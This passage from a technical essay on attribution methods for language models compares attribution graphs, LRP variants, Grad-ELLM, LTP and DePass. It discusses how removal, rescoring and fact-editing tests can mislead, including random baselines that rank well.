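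Producing these labels requires training a separate transcoder for each model, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The transcoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so the graphs also contain error nodes that nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges before pruning. Lindsey and colleagues report that it usually takes one or two hours of reading a graph to understand the overall picture, and that they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The hidden-state graphs need no extra training and can cover much longer prompts, but the reader has to guess what each node means.

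The two kinds of graph also treat attention differently. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed, so their graphs, like CP-LRP, miss the influence tokens have through those weights. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but not to the "Aunt" before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. AttnLRP already includes this influence, although the hidden-state graphs don't separate it from the rest.

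Anthropic's researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the model's activations. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated those for "California", and the model output "Sacramento". Tan and colleagues report no such test of their graphs, but the "First" example would be a good candidate. If the graph is right, removing what "First" contributes at layers 18, 20 and 23 should make Qwen3-0.6B write "<<", and removing equally large contributions from other tokens should not.

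## Testing attributions of generated text

A removal test on a classifier compares the predicted class's score before and after removing part of the input. A generated answer is a long sequence of predictions, and many other wordings could express the same meaning. Testing attributions of generated text therefore requires choosing what to compare with the original answer and how much of the prompt to remove. Either choice can change which attribution method looks best.

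### Scoring the old answer or writing a new one

It takes less computation to keep the original answer and calculate its probability under the shortened prompt, as Walker and Ewetz did for CAGE. This rescoring misses any influence a prompt sentence has by changing earlier words of the answer, because those words stay fixed. It also counts words such as "is" and "a", which grammar makes likely whatever the prompt contains.

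The other option is to let the model write a new answer. Removing a sentence can then change an early word of the answer and, through it, everything that follows. But the result varies from one sample to the next, and someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers agree, usually with the help of another model.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to the same removals. Their method, ESCI, is a small network that learns from a model's prompts and responses to predict which prompt sentences influenced a given response sentence. It needs no access to the model's weights. For the test, they turned Wikipedia fact boxes into lists of one-fact sentences and told models to write biographies from those facts alone.

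Each attribution method selects the facts behind one target sentence of the biography. Sufficiency is how much of the target survives when the prompt contains only the selected facts. Comprehensiveness is how much survives when the prompt contains only the others, so here a low value is good. For rescoring, Rezaee and colleagues scale the target's log-probability so that the full prompt gives 1 and an empty one gives 0. For rewriting, an entailment model estimates whether the new biography supports the target sentence. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

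| Selection method | Rescored, only selected facts | Rescored, selected facts removed | Rewritten, only selected facts | Rewritten, selected facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| ESCI | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

String matching picks the facts that share wording with the target, and LIME fits a linear model to the effects of many random removals. String matching does much better than ESCI under rescoring, with a gap between the two conditions of 0.73 against 0.12, but ESCI does slightly better under rewriting, with a gap of 0.11 against 0.06. Removing the matching facts reduces support for the original wording by four fifths, yet biographies rewritten without those facts support the target almost as well as biographies written from those facts alone.

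Rescoring also favors methods that resemble it. Rezaee and colleagues therefore used only rewriting to compare ESCI with methods that use a model's probabilities or internals. None of those methods was a version of LRP. Leave-one-out on sentences, which rescores the target after each removal, had a gap of 0.12 on Llama, about the same as ESCI.

### When a method wins by keeping more text

A random selection of half the facts should have a gap near zero, because the two halves are interchangeable. The random selections in the table have gaps of −0.18 and −0.24 because they contain few facts. The model therefore gets far less text when the test keeps only those facts than when it removes them. The other methods may also select different amounts of text, since the test keeps every sentence with a score above zero or a small threshold.

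Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, examined this problem for tokens. Ordinary perturbation curves avoid it, since they remove the same number of tokens for every method at each step, but they use only the ranking. Zhao and Shan proposed a test in 2024 that also uses the sizes of the scores. It treats each score $s_i$, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token $i$, and replaces the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones:

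$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Here $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance when each token $i$ is kept with probability $s_i$, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ is the distance when each is kept with probability $1 - s_i$. Higher scores are better on both measures.

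The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps an average of 2 tokens and the second keeps 1.3. The first is likely to have better sufficiency just because the model receives more of the prompt. It may also have better comprehensiveness, because the comprehensiveness test removes more tokens for the first method.

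The correction is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, the first method needs $\alpha = 1$ and the second needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which turns its scores into 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Both methods then get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

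On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the methods had kept very different amounts of text before the correction. These are seven of the nine methods:

| Method | Words kept originally | Original sufficiency (rank) | Corrected sufficiency (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.557 (2) |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.572 (1) |
| Gradient size | 21 | 0.087 (5) | 0.420 (4) |
| Gradient times activation, one layer | 19 | 0.091 (3) | 0.384 (8) |
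| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (4) | 0.412 (5) |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 (8) | 0.526 (3) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (9) | 0.398 (7) |

The two sufficiency columns can be compared only by rank, because the corrected figure is an area over many retention levels. In the corrected column, attention rises from eighth to third, and gradient times activation falls from third to a tie for last. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, stays first. It multiplies value vectors by the gradient of the logit and by a loosened form of the attention weights, which spreads its scores over many tokens.

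The correction equalizes the amount of text, but the result still depends on how raw scores are converted to the range from 0 to 1. If the first method in the example halved all its scores, it would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.47, and the keeping probabilities would be 0.69, 0.57, 0.41 and 0.34 instead of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

That conversion would matter a lot for LRP, which Huang and Chan did not test, because its relevances can be negative. Negative relevances set to zero, the obvious choice, would stay at zero when raised to any positive power. If 60 percent of the tokens had zero relevance, the method could never keep more than 40 percent of them and would miss the higher targets.

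### Random scores that beat real methods

The most worrying row in the table is the one for random scores, which stay in second place after the correction. The pattern extends beyond IMDb. Huang and Chan used five datasets: two sets of reviews, yes-or-no questions, questions about stories and biographies. For the last two, which require generated text, they tested every fifth token of the answer and averaged the results. The table shows averages over the five datasets:

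| Method | Llama 8B, sufficiency | Llama 8B, comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B, sufficiency | Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| Gradient size | 0.339 | 0.756 | 0.348 | 0.405 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
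| Value Zeroing | 0.221 | 0.706 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

Random scores rank second on both measures for Llama and first on comprehensiveness for Mistral. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral depends on more widely spread tokens, partly because of its grouped-query attention, but Llama 3.1 also uses it. A lead over integrated gradients is weak evidence for a method when random scores can rank first on the same test.

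Zeroing embeddings may be part of the problem. On the yes-or-no questions, random scores gave Llama a comprehensiveness of 2.38, which means that zeroing part of the prompt changed the prediction more than twice as much as zeroing all of it. This score therefore can't reflect how much evidence the test removed.

Tests that use only the ranking of tokens order the weakest methods more sensibly. Huang and Chan removed (deletion) or restored (insertion) 5 percent of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted class changed. On Llama, random scores came last in both tests. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing one token at a time, had the lowest corrected sufficiency but the best average deletion score. Grad-ELLM was in the middle or lower for insertion. Huang and Chan attribute this to its dense scores, in which a little noise can swap the order of two words.

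They also tried keeping the attention weights from the original prompt while the model processed the altered one. Random scores then had the lowest sufficiency on both models, and Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine. The disturbance of attention by zeroed embeddings is at most an incomplete explanation of why random scores had done well, because on Llama-3.1-70B they also had the lowest sufficiency when attention was free to change. Fixing the weights would also be a poor way to compare AttnLRP with CP-LRP, because it removes the effects on which the two methods differ.

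The top of the ranking also changed on the 70B model. For sufficiency, last-layer attention rose from second to last on the 8B model to first, with 0.619, and Grad-ELLM was fifth with 0.593. Grad-ELLM led on comprehensiveness by 0.420 to 0.416. Such a small lead is weak evidence, especially since Huang and Chan say they chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM by its results on the same two measures.

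### Disruption and recovery

In *Dual Path Attribution*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that they later renamed layer-wise target propagation (LTP). Their test uses each method's ranking of the tokens, so it removes the same amount for every method. To measure disruption, they zero the tokens in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and average the probability of the correct next token along the way, as a percentage of its original value. To measure recovery, they start with an input of zeros, restore the tokens in the same order and take the same average. The total is recovery minus disruption.

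The largest model they tested was Qwen2.5-32B, on short factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by":

| Method | Disruption (lower is better) | Recovery (higher is better) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 10.3 | 41.4 | 31.0 |
| Last-layer attention | 10.6 | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Mean attention | 12.1 | 33.1 | 21.0 |
| Random | 20.0 | 29.8 | 9.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.6 | 27.7 | 9.1 |
| DePass | 12.3 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
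| Information flow routes | 18.8 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Gradient times input | 21.5 | 26.9 | 5.4 |

LTP has the best total here and in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models. The exceptions are IMDb reviews on Llama-2-7B, where mean attention scores 31.9 and LTP 26.3, and the factual prompts on Qwen3-4B, where DePass scores highest. A random ranking should have a total of zero if both curves cover the same numbers of tokens, but its total is 9.8, which may come from rounding on very short prompts. This makes 9.8 a better reference point than zero.

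A test should both remove and restore tokens, because a token can be necessary for an answer without being much use on its own. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each hidden state into one part per input token and carries the parts forward with the attention weights fixed. Removing the tokens that DePass ranks highest, for example, does nearly as much damage as removing LTP's, but restoring them first works worse than restoring random tokens.

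The baselines include no version of LRP, but LTP's default rules are the same as AttnLRP's, including the equal split at products. Jantsch and colleagues also varied how LTP divides the credit. At one extreme, all of it goes through the values and the ungated factor, as in the version of CP-LRP for gated models. On IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B, the total fell from 38.3 with the default split to 27.4 at that extreme. This is in effect another comparison that favors AttnLRP over CP-LRP.

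The same scores are harder to interpret for attention heads and neurons. On the 32B model, LTP's average recovery for components on the factual prompts was 188 percent. Recovery exceeds 100 percent because restoring the helpful components first, while the opposing ones are still missing, makes the model more confident than it originally was. An accurate account of the model's behavior would give a recovery of 100 percent, so the higher figure is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

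Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing creates unusual inputs. As a check, they compared LTP's scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B with activation patching on the name-completion task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. They did not check the token scores this way, and every test here concerns one next token rather than a whole answer.

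### What a failed removal can mean

If removing a passage with a high attribution score changes the answer no more than removing some other passage, the attribution may be wrong. It is also possible that another passage contains the fact needed for the answer, so either copy is enough. This should be common in retrieval-augmented generation, since a search for one question tends to fetch several documents that answer it.

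The model may also know the fact already. Rezaee and colleagues explain their rewriting results this way, saying that models can write plausible text from memory. Even the best selection on Llama left a comprehensiveness of 0.42. Their explanation is likely for well-known people, but their entailment score is weak evidence for it because they discard the verdict "neutral" and force a choice between support and contradiction. A new biography that never mentions a person's birthplace neither supports nor contradicts a sentence about it, yet it may still get a score of 0.5. Biographies written from an empty list of facts would have provided a baseline for both problems, but the comparison doesn't include any.

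Question-only accuracy is a more direct measure of stored knowledge. Hong and colleagues had models complete factual statements with and without a false claim in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B was right 60.6 percent of the time without the claim and 3.3 percent of the time with it. When they masked the tokens that DePass identified as misleading, accuracy rose to 59.2 percent. This is good evidence that DePass found the influential tokens, because the claim and the model's stored knowledge led to different answers. If the claim had been true, masking it might not have changed the model's answers.

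Finally, if zeroing any passage makes the input unnatural enough to degrade the model's output, removing the important passage will appear to do no more harm than removing an irrelevant one.

### Editing passages instead of removing them

Changing a fact in the prompt avoids most of these problems. If a passage recommends an ultrasound at 24 weeks, a tester can change the number to 31 and run the model again. The prompt stays the same length and still reads normally, and the tester can check whether the answer contains "24" or "31" without an entailment model.

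One edit is not enough to separate the explanations, but three are. The tester changes the fact in the high-scoring passage alone, then only in the other passages that state it, and then in all of them. In the simplest cases, the answer would respond as follows:

| Reason the removal test failed | Edit the high-scoring passage | Edit the other passages | Edit all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution, the model used another passage | Same answer | New answer | New answer |
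| Redundant evidence | Same answer | Same answer | New answer |
| Stored knowledge | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Unnatural input in the removal test | New answer | Same answer | New answer |

When passages disagree, a model may follow the majority or mention both numbers, so the tester should sample several answers and count how often each number appears. The tester can also rescore the answer by subtracting the logit of "31" from the logit of "24" at the position where the number appears. This difference would reveal even a shift too small to change the answer, but the method works directly only if the tokenizer treats each number as one token.

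In Hong and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the false claim even though it had often learned the right answer in training. Editing a passage can therefore show that the passage overrides the model's memory, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the passage when the two agreed. That requires a separate check. Asking the question without any documents shows whether the model could have answered from memory alone. A better test uses passages about invented people and products, which the model can't have learned about in training.

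A tester comparing attribution methods should have each one pick the same number of passages of similar length, which applies Huang and Chan's correction to passages. The comparison should include two baselines, one that picks passages at random and one that picks them by word overlap with the answer. An LRP score passes if editing its top passage changes the answer more often than editing the passages picked by either baseline. When several passages contain the same evidence, a good attribution should divide the relevance among them, and the tester should edit them together. If the answer stays the same after every edit, a passage's high relevance is not evidence that the model took the fact from it.
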